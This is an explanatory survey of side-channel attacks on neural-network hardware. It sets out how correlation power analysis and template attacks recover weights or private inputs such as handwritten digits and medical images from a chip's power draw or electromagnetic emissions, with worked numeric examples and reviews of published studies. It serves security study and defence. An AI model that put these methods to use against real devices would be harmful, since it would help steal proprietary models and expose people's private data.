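# Recovering neural network weights or inputs from a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions

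## What a chip's power use and emissions reveal about its arithmetic

Side-channel analysis means working out what a device is computing from physical by-products such as its power draw, electromagnetic emissions or running time. Cryptographers developed it in the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards and similar devices. Since 2018 researchers have also used it to try to recover the weights and inputs of neural networks. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how well the network does its job. The input is the data given to the network on a particular run, such as a photograph. With few exceptions, attackers had to know one already to recover the actual values of the other.

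### The sum inside a neuron

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs. The weights w and the bias b are learned in training. The activation function f is a fixed non-linear rule. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so "input" can mean the pixels of an image or, deeper in the network, the numbers computed by the previous layer.

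After training, the weights stay the same on every inference (one run of the trained network on one input), while the inputs change. So someone who wants a weight can record the chip thousands or millions of times as that weight multiplies different numbers. Someone who wants an input usually gets a single recording. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a systematisation of the whole field, gives the example of a surveillance camera, which outside the laboratory never films exactly the same frame twice.

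A chip computes a long weighted sum in steps, and the running total after each step is called a partial sum. With weights 3, −2 and 5 and inputs 4, 1 and 2, the partial sums are 12, 10 and 20. Each partial sum depends on the previous one and on one new weight, or a few new weights if the hardware adds several products per step. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this dependence on Nvidia GPUs, chips that do many such calculations in parallel. The attack targets image networks, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture and compute a weighted sum at every position. A 3×3 kernel gives a chain of nine products, and the chip reuses the same nine weights at the next position.

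### From switching bits to a trace

A chip holds each bit as an electrical charge, or the lack of one, on a tiny capacitance in its circuits. Changing a 0 into a 1 means charging that capacitance, and the charge has to come from the power supply. Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, gives the resulting power for CMOS, the standard transistor technology, as

P = C · V² · p · f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f here the clock frequency, and p the probability that a bit goes from 0 to 1. The chip's design and settings fix the first three. The data determine p. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, offer a plain illustration: a processor that adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may switch more transistors than one that adds 01 and 00.

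The same currents produce a magnetic field. By the Biot–Savart law, the field around a short piece of wire is proportional to the current in it and weakens with the square of the distance, so the field depends on the data in the same way the current does. A real chip's emissions are far more complicated than those of one piece of wire, but they still depend on the data.

A trace is a recording of this signal over time, in practice a long list of voltage readings. Kocher and colleagues recorded traces by putting a resistor in the ground line of a smart card and sampling the voltage across it 100 million times a second. While the card ran AES, a standard cipher that repeats a scrambling step ten times, the plotted trace showed a visible pattern repeating ten times. Reading information directly from the shape or timing of a trace is called simple power analysis.

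Individual data values are much harder to see. In 4,000 traces from the same card, at the moment when it computed one particular byte, the readings averaged 116.9 units if the byte's last bit was 1 and 121.9 if it was 0. Within each group the readings scattered with a standard deviation of about 10, twice the gap between the averages. One reading therefore says very little about the bit, and an attacker has to pool many of them statistically. (That the 0 cost more power here is an accident of circuit layout. On another chip it could be the 1.)

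How much an attacker sees depends on where they measure. A resistor in the supply line picks up the total current of every circuit the line feeds, including those unrelated to the secret. Some devices also have built-in power sensors, and if software can read them, the attacker may not need physical access.

A near-field probe is a small coil held directly above the chip. Because the field weakens quickly with distance, the coil mostly picks up the circuits right beneath it, and placing it over the right block excludes much of the noise. It also picks up the direction of the current, which a power measurement cannot show. However, the attacker has to get the probe close to the chip. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, opened the package of their microcontroller (a small single-chip computer like those in appliances) to get a cleaner signal. On many GPUs the heatsink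 is in the way, and removing it from a powerful consumer card can overheat the card and end the attack.

Further out, the field becomes a radio wave that an ordinary antenna can receive. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) uses a textbook formula for where this "far field" begins, R = 2D²/λ, where D is the size of the radiating object and λ is the wavelength. For an Nvidia RTX 4090, with a silicon die 2.5 cm across and a wavelength of about 12 cm, the formula gives roughly 1 cm. The researchers caution that the die may not be the part that radiates, which would change the boundary. They placed an antenna 25 cm from the die with the computer's glass casing removed, and 100 cm from it with glass in between. Neither position required any change to the graphics card. But the signal is much weaker at that range, and the antenna cannot single out one block of the chip as a coil can.

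### Predicting the signal from the data

To recover a number from a trace, an attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the signal for any value the chip might be handling. Most attacks use one of two very crude models.

The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it. Twelve is 1100 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other. Going from 12 (1100) to 10 (1010) flips the two middle bits, so the distance is 2.

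The choice matters for the partial sums in the example above. Written with five bits, 12, 10 and 20 are 01100, 01010 and 10100, which all have Hamming weight 2, so they would look identical on a chip whose signal followed the Hamming weight. The Hamming distances differ, because the step from 12 to 10 flips two bits and the step from 10 to 20 flips four.

The power model that fits depends on what the circuit held just before. *Side-channel analysis of cryptographic implementations* (Batina, 2023) describes the two standard cases. In the first, a new value overwrites the old one in a register (a small storage cell inside the processor), and the power follows the number of bits that flip, called the Hamming distance. In the second, a microcontroller moves a value over its bus, the shared set of wires between its parts, and often sets all those wires to zero beforehand. When it does, the Hamming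 distance is the number of 1s in the value, called the Hamming weight.

Hamming weight is therefore the usual model for microcontrollers, and Hamming distance is the usual model for GPUs, FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reprogram) and chips custom-built for one task. Batina and colleagues give the same pairing in their 2018 paper. It is a rule of thumb, and *BarraCUDA* considers both models for GPUs because a GPU has buses as well as registers. For neural networks, the overwritten register is often the better target, because an accelerator (any hardware that does a network's multiplications in parallel) tends to replace one partial sum with the next in the same place.

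Both models wrongly treat every bit as using the same power and a change from 0 to 1 as equal to a change from 1 to 0, although the supply current in CMOS peaks when a bit changes from 0 to 1. Standaert also lists several sources of noise that such models don't capture, including whatever else the chip is computing at the time, which on a GPU is a lot. The models still work because the attacker only needs the right guess to predict the traces better than the wrong ones do, even if it predicts them badly. For more accuracy, an attacker can record an identical device handling known data and match the unknown signal against those recordings, which is called a template attack.

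The storage format matters too. The usual 8-bit format for signed integers stores 2 as 00000010, which has one 1 bit, and −2 as 11111110, which has seven. An attacker who assumes the wrong format will therefore predict the wrong signal even after guessing the weight correctly.

### Why anyone would want the weights or the inputs

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training large models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Developers also often train or refine their models on data that nobody else has, so a competitor can't simply repeat the work. But anyone who obtains the weights and the architecture (the types, sizes and connections of the layers) has a working copy. A competitor can also imitate a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, though its owner can make this harder by limiting the number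 of queries or making the answers less precise. Neither measure prevents an attacker from recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a coil placed above it.

An attacker can also use the weights to search for inputs that fool the network, test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or try to reconstruct some of that data. Horváth and colleagues think that slightly wrong weights may still be good enough for finding inputs that fool the network. A faithful copy needs more accurate weights, since small errors grow from layer to layer.

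Inputs are worth protecting mostly because they can be private, such as a medical scan, a face in front of a camera with built-in recognition, or a question typed to a chatbot. The eavesdropper could be the company that runs the hardware or anyone who can get near it. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine, though the employee wants the model rather than the inputs.

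Encryption protects data on a disk or in transit over a network, but a chip has to decrypt the data before it can compute with it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) discusses medical images that are sent encrypted to the device that analyses them. Someone tapping the connection can't read the images, but once the device decrypts them, the pixel values affect which bits switch in its circuits. The same is true of the weights in an encrypted model file, even if the manufacturer has locked the device's debugging port.

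Homomorphic encryption would in principle close this gap by letting a computer calculate on data without decrypting them, but Méndez Real and Salvador (2021) judged its computing overhead too heavy for the systems of the day. Chip makers have instead adopted confidential computing, which needs less computation. In a white paper on its data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA (2025) acknowledges that until recently security measures protected data in storage and in transit but left data in use at risk. Confidential computing isolates the calculation inside protected hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot look into, and encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU. This makes the memory harder to read, but the GPU still decrypts the data it receives, so the current its multipliers draw still depends on the unencrypted numbers.

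### What the attacker has to know first

Every published attack starts from some prior knowledge, and the amount varies a good deal. Horváth and colleagues sorted the physical attacks they knew of by goal and by what the attacker knew at the start. All these attacks assume that the attacker is close to the device, can record and analyse its power use or emissions, and has an identical device to practise on, and that the target has no countermeasures. The table lists what each attack requires beyond that. In the table, "correlation" means testing each candidate for a secret number by how well the signal predicted from it matches the traces.

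| Goal and method | What the attacker knows or can do beforehand | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by correlation | Size and values of the inputs; architecture; for some attacks also the hardware design | Weights, to a limited precision |
| Inputs, by correlation | Size of the input; architecture; weights | Input values |
| Inputs, by matching against earlier recordings | Size of the input; architecture; can run own inputs through the target first | Estimates of input values |
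| Inputs, from the strength and timing of the signal | Size of the input, architecture or both, but not the weights | Outline of an image |

All eleven attacks on weights in their classification assume known inputs. To test whether a weight is 3, the attacker multiplies 3 by the input, adds the previous partial sum and predicts how many bits will flip, which is impossible without the input. Even an attacker who could read the first product in the example, 12, directly from the trace would not know whether it came from 3 × 4, 2 × 6 or 12 × 1. For deeper layers, the attacker has to calculate each layer's inputs from the weights recovered so far.

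The assumption that an attacker knows the network's inputs is fairly realistic. Cryptanalysts have long assumed the same about the messages that a device encrypts, and someone who has bought a smart camera can put any picture in front of it. In a known-input attack the attacker only sees the inputs, while a chosen-input attack requires enough control over the device to pick them too. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues use known inputs for weights in a 16-bit floating-point format but call for chosen inputs when the weights are 8-bit integers, to keep the number of candidates manageable.

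The two correlation attacks in the classification that recover inputs both rely on known weights. Batina and colleagues describe a natural setting for this, in which someone runs confidential patient records through a public network. If the network is secret, the attacker has to extract its weights first, and every error in them carries over into the recovered input. Horváth and colleagues conclude that this dependence makes input recovery less practical. That seems right for proprietary models, but much less so for the many networks whose weights anyone can download.

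Attacks that don't rely on knowing the weights use coarser clues. A stronger signal or a longer operation tends to mean a larger input value, which may be enough to tell an object from its background. Horváth and colleagues went further and inferred which handwritten digit a network was processing, without assuming knowledge of its weights or architecture.

Traces also reveal the network's architecture, because layers of different types and sizes produce different patterns. Attackers often recover the architecture first, since the attacks that extract exact weights or inputs depend on knowing it.

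## Finding an unknown number that is multiplied by known ones, 1999 to 2017

Cryptographers had a method for recovering a fixed secret number from noisy traces almost twenty years before anyone attacked a neural network this way. The method suits ciphers because the key stays the same while the data change from message to message, and the attacker often knows the data, if only because encrypted messages travel in the open. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the key and the inputs to the messages.

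### From single bits to whole words

*Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) demonstrated the method on smart cards running DES, then a widely used cipher. DES encrypts a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes key bits into the data and passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. Only six key bits affect the output of any one table, so an attacker can guess six bits at a time, with 64 possible values to test.

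For each guess, the attacker works backwards from the encrypted messages to calculate what one bit inside the chip would have been during each encryption. The attacker sorts the traces into two groups by the value of that bit, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. If the guess is right, the calculated bits match the real ones, and the difference shows a spike whenever the chip was handling that bit. If the guess is wrong, the calculated bit is correct only about half the time, so the sorting is close to random and the two averages are nearly equal.

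In one test with 10,000 traces, the bit changed the card's current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the normal scatter of the readings at that moment. The change was still visible because averaging m traces shrinks anything unrelated to the bit in proportion to 1/√m. Eight searches of 64 guesses each give 48 of the key's 56 bits, and trying all 256 possibilities gives the other eight. Guessing the whole key at once could take 72 quadrillion attempts.

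A weakness of differential power analysis is that it predicts one bit and ignores the others the chip handles at the same time. In *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, Brier, Clavier and Olivier (2004) investigated why wrong guesses sometimes produce spikes too, occasionally taller than the right guess's. For one bit of one DES table, they found a wrong guess that predicts the bit correctly in 56 of the 64 possible cases. Recording more traces doesn't remove this kind of "ghost peak", because the wrong guess and the right one make similar predictions.

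They proposed predicting the Hamming distance of the whole word instead, and measuring its correlation with the signal. On an unprotected 8-bit chip, 40 traces were enough to find all eight six-bit pieces of a DES key. The right guesses had correlations of 87% to 92%, and the best wrong ones 67% to 77%. They had already worked out how this chip's power depended on its data, which an outsider would have to do first. This method is called correlation power analysis (CPA), and most of the attacks on weights use it.

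### The steps of the attack

The attacker first records traces while the known data vary, and notes which data belong to which trace. After that the work is all calculation:

1. Pick an intermediate value, meaning a number that the chip computes from the known data and a small piece of the secret. In a cipher this is usually the output of an S-box. In a neural network it can be the product of a weight and an input, or the partial sum after the chip has added that product.
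2. Guess the secret. For every candidate, calculate what the intermediate value would have been in each recorded run.
3. Predict the signal by applying a leakage model, such as the Hamming weight, to those values.
4. Correlate each candidate's predictions with the readings in the traces.
5. Rank the candidates by their correlation.

The measure in step 4 is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

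Here hᵢ is the predicted signal for run i, tᵢ is the actual reading, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages over all the runs. The value of r lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the readings rise and fall in exact proportion to the predictions, and near 0 when the two are unrelated. Adding a constant to all the readings, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change r. So the attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts one switching bit adds to the reading, or how much current the rest of the chip draws on average.

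Usually the attacker also doesn't know exactly when the chip handles the intermediate value, and therefore computes r separately for each point in time. Buček and Novotný (2014), in *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis With Correlation Coefficients*, do this for AES on a small microcontroller, using 500 encryptions, 50,000 readings from each and 256 candidates for the first byte of the key, which makes 12.8 million correlations. The highest is for candidate 18, and its position also shows when the chip was using that byte. The attack doesn't need a powerful computer. In a classroom example from Mooney (2025), *Power Analysis Part V*, all 1,000 traces take up 4 megabytes.

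Predicting a Hamming distance also requires knowing the value the circuit held before. Brier and colleagues showed that an attacker can guess this value too, if it is the same in every run. On an 8-bit chip, it has only 256 possible values.

### A weight of 5

Suppose a neuron has a secret weight of 5, and the attacker has recorded the chip multiplying it by the inputs 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The products are 5, 10, 15, 25, 35 and 55. In binary these are 101, 1010, 1111, 11001, 100011 and 110111, so their Hamming weights are 2, 2, 4, 3, 3 and 5. For simplicity, assume the signal is noiseless and exactly equals the Hamming weight.

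The attacker sees the six readings, knows the six inputs and tries the candidates from 1 to 10:

| Guessed weight | Predicted Hamming weights for inputs 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | Correlation with the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, 5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.77 |
| 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 4 | 0.49 |
| 3 or 6 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3, 2 | −0.10 |

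For the guess 3, the readings average 3.17 and the predictions average 2.5. The numerator of Pearson's formula is −0.5 and the denominator is √(6.83 × 3.5), or about 4.89. The correlation is therefore −0.10, so an attacker can rule out 3.

The attacker cannot rule out 10. Doubling a binary number moves its bits one place to the left and adds a zero at the end, so 25 (11001) becomes 50 (110010) and the count of 1s stays the same. This happens for every input, so guesses of 5 and 10 lead to identical predictions. Recording more traces or using a better probe doesn't help.

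The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. With the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 8, each product would be a shifted copy of the weight, so all four readings would be equal and the formula would divide zero by zero. The same happens if the attacker repeats one input. Unknown inputs are worse, because the attacker then has no predictions to correlate.

To separate 5 from 10, the attacker can target the partial sum instead of the product. If the neuron's running total is 3 when the chip adds the new product, a weight of 5 gives new totals of 8, 13, 18, 28, 38 and 58, with Hamming weights 1, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4. A weight of 10 would give 13, 23, 33, 53, 73 and 113, with Hamming weights 3, 4, 2, 4, 3 and 4. The correlation for the guess 10 drops to 0.63, while the guess 5 stays at 1.00. Doubling the weight doubles the product but not the 3, so the totals for 10 are no longer the totals for 5 shifted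 by one bit.

This only works if something already fixes the scale of the sum. If the running total starts at zero, an attacker who wrongly doubles every weight in the neuron also doubles every partial sum, which leaves all the Hamming weights and distances unchanged. A known nonzero starting total would rule out this error, and the number format can too. Signed 8-bit weights can't exceed 127, so if one weight is 70, the attacker can reject the doubled set because it would contain 140.

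Ciphers largely avoid this problem because their S-boxes give unrelated-looking outputs for similar inputs. Brier and colleagues found that wrong guesses follow a simple pattern when there is no S-box and the key is mixed in by exclusive-or, which flips a data bit wherever the key has a 1. If a guess has k wrong bits out of m, its correlation is the right guess's correlation times (m − 2k)/m. One wrong bit in eight lowers the correlation by only a quarter. A guess with all eight bits wrong correlates just as strongly as the right one, but negatively. In *An Operation-Based Metric for CPA Resistance*, Pan, den Hartog and de Vink found that some of the operations such attacks target resist CPA better than others. They developed a score for ranking operations by this resistance and checked it in simulations and on real hardware.

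### How many traces it takes

Real readings contain noise, so even the right guess gives a correlation well below 1. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in the readings that the prediction accounts for. If the bits of one product account for 1% of that variance, the right guess will give a correlation of about 0.1.

Wrong guesses don't come out at exactly zero either. With N traces, the correlation between two unrelated series scatters around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√N. To lift a true correlation ρ well clear of that, say by four standard deviations, the attacker needs about

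N ≈ (4/ρ)²

traces. For a correlation of 0.5 that is 64 traces, for 0.1 it is 1,600, and for 0.01 it is 160,000. At 0.001 it reaches 16 million. Each time the correlation halves, the attacker needs four times as many traces.

*Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) tests this on a neural network by running CPA on an unprotected implementation with 3 to 5,000 traces. With few traces, the correlations fluctuated for both right and wrong weights, and they settled as the number of traces grew.

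The four standard deviations are only an illustration, and an attacker who also searches over time needs a wider margin. Buček and Novotný say that about 30 traces would be enough for their microcontroller if the attacker knew the right moment. When an attacker instead searches 12.8 million combinations of candidate and moment, the largest correlation produced by chance will be around five standard deviations. With 500 traces, that is a correlation of more than 0.2, which the correct candidate's correlation has to exceed.

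Wrong guesses whose predictions resemble those of the right one also raise the number of traces needed. In the example above, the predictions for 7 correlate at 0.77 with those for 5. If that correlation held over many inputs, separating 5 from 7 with the same margin would take nearly nine times as many traces as separating 5 from pure noise.

Brier and colleagues calculated that if a chip handles m bits at once and the attacker can predict only l of them, the correlation is multiplied by √(l/m). They predicted 4 bits out of 32, which should have cut the correlation by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The measured loss was somewhat larger. By the rule above, a correlation √8 times lower requires eight times as many traces. If an accelerator runs 64 multipliers at once and the attacker can predict one, the same formula gives a correlation eight times lower, which requires 64 times as many traces.

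An attacker after weights can make up for a lot of this by recording for longer. Kocher and colleagues' 2011 introduction to the subject says that with enough traces an attacker can isolate extremely small correlations no matter how much noise there is. The attacker can also reuse the traces. In the paper's AES example, the attacker finds all 16 bytes of the key from the same 4,000 traces, with 256 guesses per byte. The same traces can likewise be used to find each of a neuron's weights, since every trace contains all the multiplications.

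### How a weight differs from a key

A piece of a key is a whole number of fixed length, and every value is equally likely before the attack. Weights in 8-bit integer format are similar, with 256 candidates each. But many networks store weights as real numbers, commonly in a 32-bit floating-point format with one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (which sets the power of two) and 23 for the mantissa (which holds the digits). Each weight then has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns, too many to test routinely.

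Most of these patterns are implausible because trained weights tend to be close to zero. In their 2018 attack, Batina and colleagues assumed that every weight lay between −5 and 5 and tested values in steps of 0.01, which leaves 1,000 candidates. They also used another shortcut, guessing only the first seven bits of the mantissa and setting the rest to zero, which leaves 128 candidates for the mantissa. If the true weight lies outside the assumed range, CPA will still rank some candidate first, and the attacker may not notice that all of them are wrong.

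Floating-point numbers have a similar ambiguity, because doubling one raises its exponent by one and leaves its mantissa unchanged. An attacker who looks only at the mantissa can't tell 5 from 10 or 2.5, and has to recover the exponent separately.

The more important difference is that a slightly wrong weight is still useful, whereas a key with one wrong bit turns a message into gibberish. In one test, Batina and colleagues recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625, an error of less than 0.1%. They at first thought the attack had failed, because many bits of the top-ranked mantissa were wrong. They conclude that real-valued weights can therefore be easier to attack than keys.

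This also makes similar guesses less of a problem. Two weights that differ only in their last few digits give products with the same leading bits, so their predictions are hard to tell apart, but it hardly matters which one the attacker picks. The exception is the tie between the true weight and its double, because the two guesses are indistinguishable and the double is wrong by 100%.

Keys are easier to recover than weights in one respect, because an attacker can check a candidate key by decrypting a message and seeing whether the result makes sense. A single weight can't be checked this way, so an error shows up later, if at all, when the partial sums calculated from the wrong weight stop matching the traces.

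### When the input is the secret

Every number in the table stays the same if 5 is instead an unknown input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 are six weights that the attacker knows. This is because multiplication gives the same products in either order. The tie between 5 and 10 therefore remains too. As far as the arithmetic goes, anyone who can extract a weight can extract an input.

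What changes is the supply of data. If an input occurs only once, all six products have to come from the same recording.

Horizontal analysis was developed for a similar situation in cryptography. RSA, a widely used public-key cipher, decrypts a message by raising it to a secret power in a long series of multiplications. One defence randomises that power on every run, so traces from different runs no longer share a secret. Horizontal analysis gets around this defence by running the statistics over the many multiplications inside one trace. Batina and colleagues attribute the method to work that Clavier and others published in 2010.

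To recover a network's input, the attacker cuts a single trace into pieces, one for each multiplication that involves the unknown input, and treats the pieces as separate traces. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every input and multiplies it by a weight of its own, so a layer of 100 neurons supplies 100 pieces for each input. Batina and colleagues needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably on a simple microcontroller that performs them one after another.

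The network's design limits N, and the attacker can't raise that limit unless the device happens to process the same input again. With N = 100 pieces, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so with a margin of four standard deviations, only a correlation above 0.4 would stand out.

The attacker also has to know where in the trace each multiplication starts, since misaligned pieces add noise. On an accelerator that multiplies one input by many weights in the same clock cycle, the pieces overlap in the trace and can't be cut apart, so the method suits small processors better than the chips that run most large networks.

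Since the attacker can't get more data, they can use a template attack to get more out of each reading. From recordings of known data, made on the target or an identical device, the attacker builds a template for each value, consisting of the average signal and how the readings scatter around it. The attacker then calculates how likely the unknown signal is under each template.

The smart card's readings averaged 116.9 for a 1 bit and 121.9 for a 0. If the scatter is 10 units in both cases, a single reading of 125 is about 1.3 times as likely for a 0 as for a 1, which is weak evidence. These ratios multiply across independent readings, so after 44 readings of the same bit the attacker would be right about 95% of the time. In practice, a template covers many points of the trace and how the noise at those points is related, so one trace can supply much of this evidence. The 1999 paper by Kocher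 and colleagues reported that an automated version of their attack with templates could find DES keys from most smart cards with fewer than 15 traces.

Templates don't need an assumed leakage model, as CPA does, because the attacker has already measured how the device leaks. They do require earlier access to a device for those measurements, and a second device of the same type never behaves exactly like the first. Templates can also recover inputs without the attacker knowing the target network's weights. If the attacker can run known inputs through that network beforehand, the recordings already include the effect of its weights.

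## The first input image recovered from an accelerator's power use, 2018

In 2018 Wei, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong published *I Know What You See*. They recorded the power use of a neural-network accelerator on an FPGA while it classified handwritten digits, then rebuilt the digits from the recordings. They used two methods, one with templates and a cruder one without. A separate image classifier correctly identified about nine in ten of the digits rebuilt with templates.

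### The circuit under attack

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each is a 28×28 greyscale image with light strokes on a black background and brightness values from 0 to 255. The first of the network's four layers was a convolution with 64 kernels, so the chip passed the same image through the same circuit 64 times per inference, each time with different weights.

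The accelerator followed a design that Ritchie Zhao and colleagues published in *Accelerating Binarized Convolutional Neural Networks with Software-Programmable FPGAs* (2017). It runs binarised networks, whose weights are each 1 or −1, so multiplying a pixel by a weight either leaves it unchanged or flips its sign.

Wei and colleagues attacked the first layer because it processes the raw image and because the chip computes it from a few pixels at a time. The chip does this with a line buffer, a common structure in image-processing hardware. For a 3×3 kernel, the line buffer stores the three most recent rows of the image. In each clock cycle it takes in one new pixel, moves the 3×3 window along by one position and computes one weighted sum. In simulations of four configurations, the part that multiplies and adds always used more than 80% of the line buffer's power. The total power is therefore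 a rough measure of the computation inside the window.

### One power figure per clock cycle

Both attacks need a single number for each clock cycle, which the oscilloscope doesn't provide directly. The researchers measured the voltage across a 1-ohm resistor in the supply line. The voltage was a few millivolts, about the same as the noise, so they had to use the amplifier on the board. The amplifier blocks the constant part of the signal, which made the traces sag below zero towards the end. They simulated the amplifier to find out what it removed and added that back. They also filtered out noise above 60 MHz.

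The chip's own power wiring caused a harder problem. Its resistance and capacitance smear each cycle's consumption over time, so the trace rises sharply and then decays slowly into the cycles that follow. Undoing such a distortion directly tends to magnify small errors, so the researchers fitted curves instead. They assumed that each cycle looks like a capacitor charging and then discharging:

charging: V = Vₚ(1 − e^(−t/τ))  discharging: V = Vₚe^(−t/τ)

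Here Vₚ is the peak voltage and τ sets how fast the signal rises and decays. For each cycle, they found the best-fitting Vₚ and τ and calculated how the signal would continue to decay after the cycle ended. They counted this tail towards the cycle that caused it and subtracted it from the later readings before moving on to the next cycle.

### A silhouette from the low-power cycles

Wei and colleagues first consider a passive attacker, who can only record power use while the chip processes someone else's image. This attacker knows the image size and the size and number of the kernels, but not the weights.

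As the window slides across an evenly black area, the numbers inside it stay the same from one cycle to the next, so few bits switch and the power is low. When it crosses a pen stroke, the numbers change and the power rises. The attacker therefore marks the pixels behind low-power cycles as background and the rest as foreground. Because this method detects uniform areas, it would also mark a large patch of solid white as background, but the strokes of a digit are too thin for that to matter much.

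The attacker has to choose a power threshold to separate background cycles from the others, but there is no clear gap between them. Background cycles cluster at low power, while the others spread over a wide range, so the attacker counts the cycles at each power level and sets the threshold where the count falls most steeply. This requires only the trace under attack. The rule gave a threshold of 0.5. When the researchers tried thresholds from 0.1 to 3.0 on the power scale, one of the two kernels they compared gave the most readable images at 0.5 and the other at 0.3.

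They tested the method on 500 random MNIST images. They measured the share of pixels correctly marked as background or foreground, and the share of silhouettes that a digit classifier identified correctly. The classifier was 99.2% accurate on the original images. With 3×3 kernels, 86.2% of the pixels were correct and the classifier recognised 81.6% of the digits. With 5×5 kernels, the figures were 74.6% and 64.6%.

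*Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013) reports that an MNIST digit has on average 150 non-zero pixels out of 784, so marking every pixel as background, without recording a trace, would be right about 81% of the time. The 3×3 attack's pixel score is five points above that baseline, and the 5×5 attack's is below it. The recognition rates are much better evidence than the pixel scores that the attack works, because guessing among ten digits succeeds only about 10% of the time.

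The attack works less well with larger kernels because the attacker learns only whether the whole window is uniform. A single stroke pixel in the window raises the power, and the attacker may then mistake background pixels in the same window for foreground. The power in a cycle depends on the window's old and new positions, which together span four columns for a 3×3 kernel and six for a 5×5 kernel. A vertical stroke two pixels wide affects the power in five consecutive cycles with the smaller kernel and seven with the larger one.

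The recovered digits look fatter than the originals, and narrow gaps tend to close. With 5×5 kernels, the classifier's accuracy on 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 dropped sharply. It recognised around 90% of the 8s, but only because it tended to classify any fat shape as an 8.

### Looking up patches in a library of known images

The second attacker is active and can run their own images through the accelerator, recording the power, before any private data arrive. These recordings make it possible to estimate actual brightness values.

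When a 3×3 window moves one column to the right, its old and new positions together cover three rows and four columns. So 12 pixels affect the power in one cycle, and with 256 brightness values each they have 256¹², or about 7.9 × 10²⁸, possible combinations (the paper gives 10²⁹). That is too many to try, and they couldn't be told apart from a single power reading anyway, because vast numbers of them must give nearly the same reading.

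The attacker gets more readings from the other kernels. Each kernel combines the same 12 pixels with a different pattern of plus and minus signs, so the circuit computes different sums and uses a different amount of power. Wei and colleagues found that nine of the 64 kernels were enough, and that the nine readings together could identify the patch. An input normally appears only once, but the attacker can still collect all nine readings because the accelerator applies every kernel to the image within one inference.

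The researchers built the template from 300 of their 500 images. In this attack, the template is a list that pairs the 12 pixel values of each cycle's patch with that cycle's nine power figures. The line buffer takes in one pixel per cycle, so 300 images of 784 pixels give roughly 235,000 entries. That is a tiny fraction of the possible patches, but digits consist mostly of black areas and similar strokes, so the list still contains something close to most patches of a new digit.

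To identify an unknown patch, Wei and colleagues split its nine readings into three groups of three. For each group, they collected every stored patch whose three readings were within a set distance of the measured ones, about 5,900 patches per group on average. They then kept only the patches that appeared in all three sets, about 1,570. They say that simply choosing the stored patch with the nearest fingerprint easily fails because the list of stored patches is too short.

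They had to choose the distance carefully. At a tenth of the distance they chose, only 48 candidates survived on average, but many cycles had no match at all, and the best surviving candidate was almost three times as far from the true patch.

That still leaves well over a thousand candidates for each cycle, and the attacker narrows them down by fitting patches together. Neighbouring patches overlap, so most pixels belong to several of them, and the right candidates should match on the pixels they share. The attacker starts with one candidate for a randomly chosen cycle and places its 12 pixels on an empty canvas. The next cycle is the one whose patch overlaps most with the pixels already placed, and the attacker adds the candidate that differs least from them, continuing until the image is complete. The attacker repeats this for every candidate of the starting cycle, keeps the image with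 the smallest total mismatch, and averages any values that still differ at each pixel.

On the other 200 images, the classifier recognised 89.8% of the digits recovered from 3×3 kernels and 79% of those from 5×5 kernels, 8 and 14 percentage points more than it recognised from the silhouettes.

Most of the attack's success came from the jigsaw step. When the researchers skipped it and averaged all the candidates for each pixel, the recognition rates fell to 15% and 10%. The average pixel error was small either way, at 2.98 on the 256-level scale without the jigsaw step and 1.65 with it. An image with a small average error can still be unreadable if the errors are at the edges of the strokes.

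Building the template took 216 seconds. Recovering one image took another 200 seconds, 157 to find candidates and 43 to fit them together.

### Does the attacker need the weights?

Wei and colleagues say they recover the image "without knowing the detailed parameters in the neural network". Later authors disagree about whether the attacker needs the parameters. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) write in *Leaky Nets* that the attack assumes complete knowledge of the first layer's parameters, and Méndez Real and Salvador also list the parameters among what the attacker must know. Horváth and colleagues describe the template as a method for an attacker who does not know them.

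Horváth and colleagues describe the procedure correctly, since the attacker never calculates anything with a weight. The attacker can instead use recordings of the chip's power use on known images, because the chip processed those images with the real weights loaded.

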